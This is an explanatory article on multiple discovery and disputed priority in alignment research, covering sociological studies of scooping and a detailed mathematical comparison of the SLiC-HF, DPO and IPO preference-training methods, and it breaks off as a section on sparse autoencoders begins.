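# Simultaneous invention and disputed priority between AI labs and academics in alignment research

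## What it means to be first

In September 2023, a small team outside the large AI companies posted a paper on sparse autoencoders, small networks that split an AI model's internal signals into parts a person can often name. Less than a month later, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published a paper on nearly the same technique. Both teams applied it to language models and reported that the resulting parts were easier to interpret than individual neurons.

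AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, has seen several cases of simultaneous invention. These raise the question of priority, the recognised claim to have been first with a finding or method. Such disputes are old, and Newton and Leibniz had one over calculus. In alignment research, companies and academics often face different pressures to publish. A company can keep a result to itself indefinitely, while a university researcher has little to show for a result until other people can read it.

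### The people and the terms

Alignment researchers use "lab" to mean a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. Academics work at universities and public research institutes. Independent researchers belong to neither group, and may live on a grant, attend a training programme, or work for a non-profit or a small start-up.

Most of the disputed methods work on language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, trained on a great deal of text to predict the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. The network processes its input in a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers called an activation. Sparse autoencoders break activations into components, and other methods alter activations while the model runs.

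Researchers usually announce alignment work in a preprint, a paper they post publicly, most often on the server arXiv, before other scientists have reviewed it. A preprint can appear within days of the last edit, while peer review at a conference or journal takes months.

### Multiple discovery

Robert K. Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, gave similar discoveries by scientists working independently their usual name, "multiple discoveries." Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, shortened this to "multiples." The discoveries need not fall in the same year, and Merton also counted cases where a scientist unknowingly repeated a discovery made long before. Neither similarity nor independence is easy to establish after the fact. Twin papers, which report nearly the same finding at about the same time, are a multiple discovery only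 if neither team copied the other.

The anthropologist A. L. Kroeber wrote on the subject before Merton, in 1917, and in 1922 the sociologists William F. Ogburn and Dorothy S. Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. People usually conclude from such lists that a discovery becomes close to inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem. Merton pointed out that this idea was itself a multiple, reached independently by Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein, among others. He stated a strong form of it in 1961, writing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On that view, a discovery with only one discoverer needs a special explanation, and a multiple does not.

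Other scholars doubted that the listed discoveries were the same. Bikard (2013), in *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge*, reviews the debate. The economist Jacob Schmookler complained that Ogburn and Thomas had confused a genus with its members: Henry, Morse, Steinheil, and Cooke and Wheatstone all built electric telegraphs, but they did not build the same telegraph. Don Patinkin, who studied the economists alleged to have anticipated Keynes, asked whether each of them "really meant it", that is, whether the shared idea was part of the economist's central message or only a passing remark. Susan Cozzens assumed that no two contributions are ever identical, and asked how scientists come to treat some of them as one discovery. She studied the opiate receptor, for which four teams share the credit, and found that other scientists decide afterwards which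 contributions are close enough to group together, and that this decision makes them a multiple discovery.

### Why scientists contest priority

A finding in basic science is hard to sell, and anybody can use it once it is public. The finder's reward for disclosing it is recognition. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) quotes an earlier paper by Merton: "property rights in science become whittled down to just this one". Recognition can later bring money. Ryan Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that a scientist who wants credit to turn into a university salary needs others to see the discoveries as new.

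The arrangement has a public benefit, since nobody can collect the reward without telling the world what they found. It is harsh on whoever comes second, though, and there is a reason for this beyond custom. Hill and Stein take it from the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David: a team that publishes second cannot prove that it would have finished without the help of the first paper. Readers who would happily split the credit between two independent teams have no sure way to tell an independent team from a quick imitator. (The loss from coming second is real, but smaller than structural biologists themselves expect.)

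Merton blamed this reward system for secrecy early in research and for papers rushed out to stake a claim. Scientists also learn that they ought to be modest, so many deny caring about priority. Merton's rule of thumb was that when a biographer says the subject had no interest in priority, the reader will probably find a priority fight some pages later. One of his examples is the neurologist Charcot, whose biographer approvingly quotes a eulogy that says this and, about thirty pages on, describes Charcot insisting that he was the first to recognise a form of goitre.

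Lab employees have less need to publish, because they draw a salary whether or not the lab publishes. An unpublished result can still be worth a lot to the lab, but it earns no priority under the ordinary rule, and this causes much of the friction between labs and outsiders.

### How often it happens

The oldest systematic figure comes from a 1966 survey in which the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked American mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether another scientist had ever "anticipated" (scooped) them. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reports that, of the 1,947 academics who took part, 63% had been scooped at least once in their careers, 16% more than once, and only 1.2% on their current project. *Competition in Science* (1974) reports that about a third worried about being scooped on their current work.

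The career figure and the project figure are consistent, although they look far apart. If the average respondent was halfway through a project, as Clancy assumes, the risk over a whole project was roughly 2.5%. A scientist who runs 40 projects at that risk has a 64% chance of losing at least one race. The survey's weakness is that each respondent decided what counted as the same discovery, and a scientist who has just lost a race is not a neutral judge of that.

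Hill and Stein avoided the problem by relying on a database. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to upload each finished structure to the Protein Data Bank. The bank records the deposit date and keeps the structure hidden until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. It also groups proteins by the similarity of their amino-acid sequences. Hill and Stein treated two structures as the same if they fell into a group with at least 50% similarity. They then looked for pairs in which both teams had deposited their structures before either was released. The losing team, whose structure was released second, had therefore finished its work without seeing the winner's.

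They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of the 67,297 projects in the sample, or 5%. A project's chance of losing a race between deposit and release was 2.9%, which is the source of the "about 3%" often given as the rate of simultaneous discovery. In a subsample chosen to resemble top projects, where at least one of the teams published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, the chance was 8.1%. The 822 structural biologists who answered a survey guessed 27%.

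Even this near-census covers only the last stage of a race. Some teams had collected their experimental data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out. Among the races with usable dates, Hill and Stein count 1,778 of these earlier defeats and 979 late ones. Teams that gave up before depositing anything don't appear in the data. So 5% is a minimum for structural biology, and it does not carry over to alignment research. A protein has one right structure, so two solutions are easy to compare, whereas two alignment teams can answer the same question with methods that differ in many details. Disclosure habits also differ. Four in five of the surveyed biologists rarely or never circulated a preprint.

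Michaël Bikard, a management scholar, looked for multiples in the way scientists cite. The idea comes from Cozzens: when the field regards two papers as one discovery, later authors tend to cite both, side by side in the same bracket. Bikard began with the reference lists of 42,106 articles from 15 leading journals. The program kept pairs of cited papers that had no author in common, appeared at most one calendar year apart, and had each collected at least five citations from those articles. That left 449,417 pairs. For each pair it computed the share of citing papers that cite both:

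J = c(both) / [c(first) + c(second) − c(both)]

Here c(first) and c(second) are the numbers of articles that cite each paper, and c(both) is the number that cite both. If two papers have 100 citations each and share 70 of them, J is 70/130, or 0.54. The average over all pairs was 0.073. Bikard kept only the 2,320 pairs above 0.5, then used a program to check that the citing articles placed the two references next to each other. This process identified 578 simultaneous discoveries by 1,246 teams.

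The method's bar is high enough that it could well miss a textbook multiple such as Cozzens's own case, the opiate receptor, where only about 47% of the citing papers credited more than one of the four teams. Bikard accepted such misses to keep out false matches. *Idea twins* (Bikard 2020) provides a later version of the dataset, with 10,927 pairs, for other researchers to use. Dividing that by the 29.3 million papers in the medical database PubMed gives about 0.04%, but Clancy warns against reading this as a rate, because nobody knows how many of those papers had enough citations and enough readable text around them to qualify. The method also finds twins only where the field has already shared the credit. If later authors forget the losing team, the pair drops out of the data, and those are the cases people complain about most.

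### Why famous cases give no rate

Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 cases of simultaneous discovery, Merton and a colleague later collected 264, and the psychologist Dean Simonton compiled 579. All three lists were drawn from histories of science. They prove that multiples happen but cannot show how often, since nobody counted the discoveries that had only one discoverer or the attempts that led nowhere. Merton conceded that we usually do not know how many other people were working on a problem without solving it.

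Bikard recounts a toy model by the historian Derek de Solla Price that illustrates the difficulty. A thousand blindfolded people each reach at random for one apple on a tree that has a thousand. If λ is the average number of hands per apple, here 1, the chance that an apple gets exactly k hands is close to e^(−λ)λ^k/k!. About 368 apples get no hand, 368 get one, and 264 get two or more, so 42% of the picked apples are multiples. With 60 people instead of a thousand, λ drops to 0.06 and the share of multiples to 3%. Given enough trees, either group size would produce a list of 148 apples with two hands on them, and a reader could not tell from the list how many people had reached into each tree.

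Famous discoveries are also a biased sample. Hill and Stein argue in *Race to the Bottom* that the projects with the most scientific potential attract the most competitors, which fits the rates of 8.1% for top projects and 2.9% overall. The discoveries that get into histories are therefore the most likely to have had a second team close behind. Similarly, the twin papers that alignment researchers argue about got attention because their methods turned out to matter. Those papers are useful for studying what happened in each case, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often labs and outsiders develop the same idea at about the same time.

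The low rates also count against Merton's claim that every discovery is a multiple in principle. Clancy calculates that if a rival has a 2 to 3% chance of publishing a given idea each year, and the original discoverer drops it, there is a 54 to 67% chance that nobody else publishes it within 20 years. But the calculation treats all ideas alike and keeps the yearly chance constant, and Clancy doubts both assumptions. Merton may be nearly right about ideas that many people already know to be important.

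### Six events that can count as first

Two people with perfect records can still disagree about who was first, because they have different events in mind. A team has an idea, gets it to work, tells colleagues, posts a paper, gets the paper through peer review and at some point persuades the field to use the method. The dates below are invented for two teams that don't hear of each other until the first preprint appears.

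| Event | Company team | University team | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the idea | 12 January | 3 March | Company |
| Gets it to work | 20 June | 9 May | University |
| Tells colleagues | 22 June, at an internal talk | 30 July, at a seminar | Company |
| Posts a preprint | 2 October | 11 September | University |
| Passes peer review | never submits | 16 January | University |
| Persuades the field | by February | by April | Company |

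The company team can truthfully say it had the idea seven weeks before anyone else, and the university team can truthfully say it had both the first working version and the first public one. A student who takes up the method in March will probably have learned it from the company's paper and may credit the company without checking who was first.

Some of these events are also easier for an outsider to check than others. An idea, a first successful run or an internal talk is recorded in a team's own files and memories. Preprints and journal acceptances have public dates. Persuasion shows up gradually in citations, so it has no single date.

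In real races, too, the winner can depend on which date counts. Hill and Stein describe two teams that solved the same complex of two proteins. The team at Leiden University collected its data on 3 February 2012, seven months before its rival at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine deposited its structure a week before Leiden did, and that structure was released on 19 June 2013, two months before Leiden's. Hill and Stein go by the release date, so they count Irvine as first. Leiden clearly worked independently, since it deposited its structure eleven weeks before Irvine's became public. In its paper, the Leiden team noted that Irvine had found an arrangement of the two proteins "essentially identical with ours".

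Patent law has had to choose which event counts as being first. Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else had applied earlier. When two applications claimed the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding to establish who had invented it first. Clancy cites 1,329 decisions of this kind between 1998 and 2014. Priority now depends mainly on who files first, which is much easier to establish but does not always settle the matter. For example, Alexander Graham Bell's and Elisha Gray's papers for the telephone reached the patent office on the same day, 14 February 1876.

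No office decides who was first to make a scientific discovery. Informally, priority goes to whoever publishes first, but a published result can go unnoticed. Merton describes discoveries that scientists published, that others overlooked, and that became part of the science only when somebody made them again. In those cases, the last person to make the discovery was the one who persuaded the field.

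## When are two methods the same: preference optimization

In May 2023, a team at Google and a team at Stanford University each posted a way to train language models on human preferences without reinforcement learning. Google's method, Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback (SLiC-HF), came out on 17 May. Twelve days later, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented the Stanford method, DPO. On 18 October, *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) added a third method, Google DeepMind's Identity Preference Optimization (IPO).

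DPO became the standard, although Google's SLiC-HF was public first. Whether Google deserves priority for DPO depends on whether the two methods are the same. Each can be written as a short formula, so readers can compare them in more detail than is possible in most priority disputes.

### The cost of reinforcement learning

A language model that has only learned to predict text does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers usually begin by training it on examples of good answers. Then they ask people to compare pairs of answers, because picking the better of two answers is easier than writing an ideal one.

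In early 2023, the usual way to learn from such comparisons was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first trained a reward model, a network that scores answers, to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. The language model then wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusted the language model to raise its scores.

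The reward model is only accurate for answers similar to those it was trained on. If the language model drifts too far from these, it can write strange answers that the reward model scores too highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage of training.

All of this takes a lot of memory and computation. The Google team counted four networks in a typical PPO set-up, often of equal size: the model in training, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that predicts from a half-written answer how well the finished one will score. SLiC-HF needs only the first of these in memory during training, a quarter of the total when all four are the same size. PPO also has to generate new answers after every update, while SLiC-HF can generate all its answers in advance, on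 as many machines as are available. Rafailov and colleagues complained of instability as well as the amount of computation.

### SLiC-HF's margin

SLiC-HF is based on SLiC, a Google method from 2022. SLiC took several of a model's outputs for the same prompt and trained the model to give higher probability to those that most resembled a human-written text. SLiC-HF uses the same procedure but ranks the outputs by human preference.

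A language model gives every possible answer a probability. For a long answer this is a tiny number, so researchers work with its natural logarithm. An answer with a log-probability of −40 is about seven times as likely as one with −42. Write x for the prompt, y_w for the preferred answer (the winner), y_l for the rejected one (the loser), and π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x. SLiC-HF adjusts the model to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

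loss = max(0, δ − [log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)]) − λ log π(y_ref|x)

The first part is the ranking loss, a hinge function that is positive until the preferred answer's log-probability exceeds the rejected answer's by a margin δ, and zero from then on. The second part, weighted by λ, raises the probability of a target text, y_ref, to keep the model close to what it learned from examples. Despite the similar name, y_ref is unrelated to the reference model, which does not appear in the formula.

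The Google team tried two ways of getting the pairs. The "direct" variant used the pairs that people had compared, with no reward model. In the "sample-rank" variant, the language model wrote several answers to each prompt, and a separate ranking model, trained on the human comparisons, sorted them into winners and losers. Only the direct variant, like DPO, uses neither reinforcement learning nor a learned model to compare answers.

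### How DPO gets rid of the reward model

The Stanford team started from the objective of RLHF and found a way to reach its solution without reinforcement learning. They assumed, as RLHF usually does, that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a hidden score r, and the chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

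p(1 beats 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning.

**Step 1: the objective.** RLHF looks for the model π that maximises

average of r(x,y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over answers sampled from π. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the same answers. It is zero when π matches the reference model π_ref and positive otherwise. The number β sets how heavily departures from the reference model count.

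**Step 2: the best possible model.** Dividing by β and flipping the sign turns this into a search for the π that minimises the average of

log π(y|x) − log[π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β)]

If the expression inside the second logarithm were a set of probabilities, this average would be a KL divergence, which is smallest when the two sides are equal. The expression doesn't add up to 1 over all answers, so the derivation divides it by its total, Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, so this leaves the best π unchanged. The result is

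π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the answer's score. Suppose there are only two answers, the reference model gives each 50%, and their scores are 1 and 0. With β = 1, the best model gives them 73% and 27%. With β = 10, the penalty is much heavier, so the probabilities move only to about 52.5% and 47.5%.

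Rafailov and colleagues credit this formula to earlier work. The formula is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could write.

**Step 3: turning the formula around.** Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

This recovers the scores from the probabilities. In the two-answer example with β = 1, log Z(x) is 0.62, so the first answer's score is log(0.73/0.5) + 0.62 = 1 and the second's is log(0.27/0.5) + 0.62 = 0.

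**The fourth step is to cancel Z.** The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both scores contain the same term β log Z(x), and subtraction removes it. The probability that a human prefers one answer to the other now depends only on the language model and the reference model.

**Step 5: the loss.** The Stanford team put the model in training, π, in the place of π* and adjusted it to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible. Define

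h = [log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)] − [log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)]

This is how much further the trained model favours the preferred answer than the reference model does. The DPO loss is then

loss = −log σ(β × h)

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the substitution loses no generality. Two sets of scores predict the same preferences and lead to the same best model if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. For any set of scores that fits the Bradley-Terry model, a language model can represent an equivalent set in this way. This is why the paper is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

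### Why IPO changed the loss

Azar and colleagues thought DPO's loss did too little to keep a model close to the reference model. Suppose every person asked prefers answer A to answer B. The Bradley-Terry model can produce a 100% preference only if the difference in scores is infinite. DPO's best model therefore gives B a probability of zero, and the penalty for moving away from the reference model has no effect, however large its weight β is.

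This happens easily with real data, since a dataset often has only a few comparisons of the same two answers. If 80% of people prefer A and three of them vote, there is a 51% chance that all three choose A. DPO would then treat the preference as certain. According to Azar and colleagues, RLHF is less prone to this because the reward model never learns the infinite scores that would fit the data perfectly. That inaccuracy keeps the language model closer to the reference model, a benefit DPO loses because it has no separate reward model.

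The general objective ΨPO maximises an increasing function Ψ of the probability q of winning a comparison, minus the usual KL penalty weighted by τ. If Ψ(q) = log[q/(1 − q)] and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the best model is the same as for RLHF and DPO. This Ψ goes to infinity as q approaches 1, which can cause overfitting, so IPO uses Ψ(q) = q instead. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes IPO as optimising the probability of beating a fixed opponent, rather than a score that stands in for it.

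The derivation follows DPO's as far as h, and then fits h to a target by least squares:

loss = (h − 1/(2τ))²

If A always wins and the reference model is neutral, IPO gives A a probability of 62% with τ = 1 and 99.3% with τ = 0.1. DPO pushes that probability to 100% at any setting.

Azar and colleagues tested this on toy problems with three or four possible answers and did not train any language models. In one problem, answer 1 beats answer 2 in 99% of comparisons but loses to answer 3 in 75%, and answer 4 beats each of the others in 75%. With τ = 0.1, DPO favoured answer 1 because of its 99% win rate against answer 2, while IPO favoured answer 4.

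### One pair of answers, three losses

Suppose the trained model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −42, and the reference model gives both −42. The difference between the two answers is 2 under the trained model and 0 under the reference model, so h is 2 − 0 = 2.

- SLiC-HF with a margin of 1: the ranking loss is max(0, 1 − 2), or 0.
- DPO with β = 0.1: the loss is −log σ(0.2), or about 0.60.
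- IPO with τ = 0.1: the target is 1/(2 × 0.1), or 5, and the loss is (2 − 5)², or 9.

The 0.60 and the 9 are on different scales, so their sizes can't be compared. Each loss's effect on training depends on how it changes as the model's lead for the preferred answer grows.

| Lead for the preferred answer | SLiC-HF ranking loss | DPO loss | IPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 9 |
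| 5 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.31 | 25 |

Once the lead reaches 1, SLiC-HF's ranking loss stops changing the model on this pair, and only the term for the target text still has an effect. Past that point, DPO keeps widening the lead, with a gradient that shrinks but never reaches zero. IPO also keeps widening the lead until it reaches 5, then reverses any further increase.

DPO's and IPO's losses also depend on the reference model. If it had also given −40 and −42, h would be 0, DPO's loss would be 0.69 and IPO's would be 25, as in the first row of the table. SLiC-HF's ranking loss would still be 0, because it depends only on the trained model.

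The difference can change which answer the trained model prefers. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by 8 and IPO's target is 5, IPO's loss is lowest when the trained model still favours the rejected answer by 3. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) makes the general point that IPO sets a fixed margin relative to the reference model, so it ranks every pair correctly only if that margin is large enough to overcome the reference model's worst mistakes. SLiC-HF's ranking loss, by contrast, reaches zero only when the trained model favours the preferred answer.

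(The numbers depend on the settings, and in one case on the version of the paper. The 2024 conference version of the IPO paper multiplies the squared term by τ, which makes the loss in the example 0.9 instead of 9. The target is still 5. Nobody would call this a different method, although the formula has changed.)

### What the experiments found

Google tested SLiC-HF on Reddit posts, using a public set of human comparisons between summaries. The main measure was how often a ranking model rated a generated summary above one written by a person. For a model with 770 million parameters (adjustable numbers), the rate was 45% after ordinary training on examples. The direct variant of SLiC-HF raised this to 82.9%, and the sample-rank variant raised it to 86.2%. With 11 billion parameters, sample-rank reached 96.1%. Generating 64 candidate summaries per post instead of 8 made almost no difference.

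The direct variant's summaries kept getting longer during training without levelling off, a flaw that its win rate doesn't reflect. Sample-rank also lengthened summaries, from about 24 words to 38. Longer summaries contain more information, so some of the gain in both variants may come from length. Google also asked people to compare SLiC-HF with an earlier 6-billion-parameter PPO model. They preferred SLiC-HF's summaries 56% of the time and rated them 3.78 out of 5 on average, against 3.7 for PPO's, which is close to a tie.

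The Stanford team used the same Reddit task, but with GPT-4 as the main judge. DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57%. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, although the two methods used different randomness settings. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO won 26%.

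The Stanford team also ran a test in which a program that detects positive film reviews supplied the preferences, so the true reward was known. Over 22 training runs, DPO got more reward than PPO at any given distance from the reference model, even when PPO could use the true reward instead of a learned one. In a dialogue test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, DPO was the only computationally efficient method to improve on the answers that people had preferred in the dataset.

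This evidence doesn't settle whether DPO works better than SLiC-HF, because the 86% and the 61% come from different judges and different models, and Stanford did not run SLiC-HF. Both teams showed that a simple loss on pairs could match PPO on models that were small even then. The Google paper came out earlier and was about as strong as the Stanford one as evidence that preference training doesn't need reinforcement learning.

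### Purpose, loss and derivation

If two methods count as the same when they do the same job, then SLiC-HF and DPO are the same. Both train a language model on pairs of answers that people have compared, without using reinforcement learning. Azar and colleagues group them together, crediting "recent works such as" DPO and SLiC-HF with showing that this was possible. This is the kind of retrospective grouping that Susan Cozzens described. By this standard, Google has priority because SLiC-HF came out 12 days before DPO.

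This standard is loose, though, because it would also cover any later method with the same purpose, including IPO. It also leaves out what engineers have to run. Jacob Schmookler's complaint about the telegraphs applies here. Don Patinkin's question, whether the idea was central to the work, has a mixed answer. Google tested its direct variant, the one closest to DPO, in a full experiment, but got its best results from sample-rank, which still needs a learned judge.

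By a stricter standard, two methods are the same only if they use the same loss. In September 2023, *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* put the losses of DPO and SLiC in one framework, describing DPO's as logistic regression and SLiC's as a support vector machine. Both are standard ways to train a program to sort things into two classes. They are closely related and often give similar results, but statisticians treat them as different methods.

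Generalized preference optimization, a framework from 2024, extends the family. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, covers it alongside statistical rejection sampling. The framework starts from β × h and applies a function to it:

- DPO: log(1 + e^(−βh))
- SLiC: max(0, 1 − βh)
- IPO: (βh − 1)²

When β = 2τ, the last line equals the IPO loss up to a constant factor. In this form, the three methods seem to differ only in the shape of the loss curve.

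The SLiC line, however, differs from what Google published, because its h depends on the reference model, which SLiC-HF's ranking loss does not use. In the worked example, with β = 0.1, the family's version gives a loss of 0.8, while the original gave 0. The two agree only in special cases, such as when β is 1, the margin is 1 and the reference model favours neither answer. The framework also leaves out SLiC-HF's second term. It shows that the methods are related, but SLiC-HF had to be made more like DPO to fit.

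SLiC-HF and DPO differ most in how they were derived. SLiC-HF came from a practical method for ranking outputs, and its hinge loss does not follow from the RLHF objective. DPO's loss is derived from that objective, so with enough data and a flexible enough model, DPO and RLHF reach the same solution. Azar and colleagues later proved that this holds even when human preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, as long as a best-fitting set of finite scores exists.

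Shared derivations are a poor test of simultaneous invention, because they often mean that one team has read the other's work. IPO's derivation is closer to DPO's than SLiC-HF's is, and *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO's central step as an "analogous reparameterization trick to DPO". But the IPO paper came out almost five months after the DPO paper, cites it, and states where it follows the Stanford argument and where it departs. No one disputes that IPO is a follow-up.

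Different derivations can also produce equivalent methods. The 2024 survey reports that a version of IPO that trains on the model's own fresh answers is equivalent to Nash-MD, which DeepMind researchers had proposed separately in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. Judged by derivation alone, these would be two methods. But if having the same ideal solution were enough to make two methods the same, DPO would be the same method as RLHF, which would ignore the reason DPO was invented.

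The most useful test is probably whether replacing one method with the other would change what an engineer has to run and what the model learns. By that test, SLiC-HF and DPO are different methods with the same purpose. Google can claim to have been first, at least among these three teams, to train on human comparisons with a simple pairwise loss instead of PPO, while Stanford can claim the DPO loss and the argument for it.

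### The older parts

Both teams relied on older work, which limits what either can claim as new. SLiC-HF took its hinge loss from the 2022 SLiC paper, and Google's review of related work mentions BRIO, another 2022 method with a similar aim. BRIO trained a summarizer to give higher probability to those of its outputs that shared more words with a human-written summary. SLiC-HF added the use of human preferences to rank outputs, and evidence that this could compete with PPO.

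The formula DPO uses for the best model in Step 2 was already familiar from research on reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and Azar and colleagues call it well known. The DPO paper cites a 2007 paper by Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal on robot control and 2019 work by Peng and colleagues, both of which weight actions by their reward. Earlier researchers still had to estimate or avoid Z(x). DPO's new step was to solve the formula for the reward and substitute the result into a model of preferences, where Z(x) cancels out.

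SLiC-HF does not contain this step, so Google did not anticipate the part of DPO that the Stanford team presented as its main insight. The step is short and looks obvious in hindsight, so two teams could easily have reached it in the same year.

### Who cited whom

The SLiC-HF paper does not mention DPO, which was not public yet. The first version of the DPO paper came out 12 days later, so it is unremarkable that it does not mention SLiC-HF. But the third version, from July 2024, still cites neither SLiC-HF nor the 2022 SLiC paper, although by then others had been discussing DPO and SLiC-HF together for most of a year.

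A missing citation cannot show whether the Stanford team knew of the Google work in May 2023. They had little reason to hide it, since DPO's derivation is plainly their own, and researchers often leave the related-work section alone when they revise an accepted paper. The omission still matters because most people first read about this kind of training in the DPO paper, and they won't learn there that SLiC-HF exists.

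The closest method that Stanford tested against DPO was "unlikelihood" training, which raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with no stopping point. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simple version of this could make the model produce nonsense. They took this as support for DPO's weighting, which gives less influence to pairs that the model already ranks correctly. SLiC-HF addresses the same danger by no longer pushing the two answers apart once the preferred one leads by a set margin. A reader who knows only the DPO paper could conclude that a pairwise loss needs a reference model to be stable, but Google's results suggest that it does not.

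The IPO paper cites both DPO and SLiC-HF in its November 2023 preprint and its conference version, but its analysis and experiments cover only RLHF and DPO. SLiC-HF plays no part after the introduction. Google DeepMind researchers were already treating DPO, Stanford's method, as the one to improve on.

### Why DPO became the standard

In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Nathan Lambert acknowledges that SLiC-HF came first but writes that it "did not catch on due to a combination of luck and effectiveness". Lambert saw this closely as a co-author of Tülu 3, one of the models trained with DPO. He does not say how much luck and effectiveness each contributed.

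Timing helped DPO catch on. In *Lecture 6* of a course based on the book, Lambert recalls that in May 2023 many groups outside the large companies were struggling to reproduce RLHF, and most openly available "aligned" models had learned only from example answers. These groups badly needed a method that a small team could run. But SLiC-HF came out the same month and offered much the same savings, so timing alone can't explain why they chose DPO.

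DPO was easier to trust and to explain. An engineer who believed in RLHF could follow the derivation and see that DPO aimed at the same solution. To use SLiC-HF, the same engineer had to accept a margin and an extra loss term because these had worked on Reddit summaries. DPO's main setting, β, was also familiar from RLHF. The core of DPO's code is four lines long, although SLiC-HF's would not be much longer. Google's results may have discouraged people from using the simpler, direct variant of SLiC-HF, which scored lower and had the problem with length.

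Lambert recalls that it took until the autumn of 2023 for people to find suitable data and settings for DPO, in particular surprisingly low learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment during training. UltraFeedback, an open dataset of answers judged by an AI system, helped. Zephyr-β, released in October, and then Tülu 2 showed that the method worked well on open chat models. Meta's Llama 3 Instruct and NVIDIA's Nemotron 4 340B later used DPO or variants of it.

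This delay is the best evidence for luck. Dozens of people spent months finding out how to make DPO work, and there is no record of a similar effort for SLiC-HF. Lambert also thinks the choice among such algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data. If so, SLiC-HF might have done nearly as well with the same attention.

Once DPO was the standard, researchers described new methods as variants of it, including some that resemble SLiC-HF. ORPO (2024) has no reference model and adds a pairwise term to the ordinary loss for training on examples. SimPO (2024) also drops the reference model and sets a target margin between the two answers. In May 2023, SLiC-HF's loss already had a margin and a term for ordinary training, and it used no reference model. ORPO and SimPO are not copies of SLiC-HF, since neither uses its hinge, but Lambert presents both in his lecture as modifications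 of DPO. Three more DPO variants, which encourage the model to explore new kinds of answers, appeared in May 2024 alone.

Lambert proposed the neutral name "direct alignment algorithms" for the whole group, and admits that it "didn't stick much". Many people simply say DPO.

### Preference optimization in 2025 and 2026

People using DPO have since found a weakness. The loss depends only on the two answers' relative probabilities, so a model can improve it by making both less likely, provided the rejected one falls further. Lambert reports seeing this in training runs for Olmo, an open model. The lost probability goes to other answers, which nobody has compared. SLiC-HF's second term works against this by directly raising the probability of a target text, and several later variants of DPO try to correct the problem in other ways.

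Reinforcement learning has also regained favor. Lambert cites several studies in which it did slightly better than DPO, probably because it trains on answers the current model just wrote, while ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of older ones. The reasoning models that followed rely mainly on reinforcement learning, so the large companies have invested in the infrastructure that DPO was meant to make unnecessary.

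DPO is still common in open models as one of several training stages. SmolLM 3 (July 2025) and Olmo 3 (November 2025) were trained first on examples, then with DPO on written-out reasoning. Liquid AI trained LFM2 with a version of DPO that adjusts for answer length, followed by reinforcement learning, and NVIDIA combined DPO with another method of the same kind for Nemotron 3. Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that most labs have the engineers to do something better.

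*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) includes a variant of IPO for safety training. The paper gives two reasons: IPO can handle cyclic preferences, and the preferences it optimises are bounded, so they cannot outweigh the penalty for moving away from the reference model, as DPO's unbounded scores can.

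## What makes two inventions independent: sparse feature dictionaries

There is little reason to think that Google or Stanford borrowed its preference method from the other. It is harder to judge whether the two sparse autoencoder papers from autumn 2023 were independent, because both teams started from the same earlier research and people on both sides had been commenting on each other's work since December 2022.

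Anthropic's paper calls the outside research independent, and Robert Huben, who co-wrote the outside paper, thought the two results replicated each other. Whether these views are right depends on how much two teams can share before their discoveries stop being independent.

### Features and superposition

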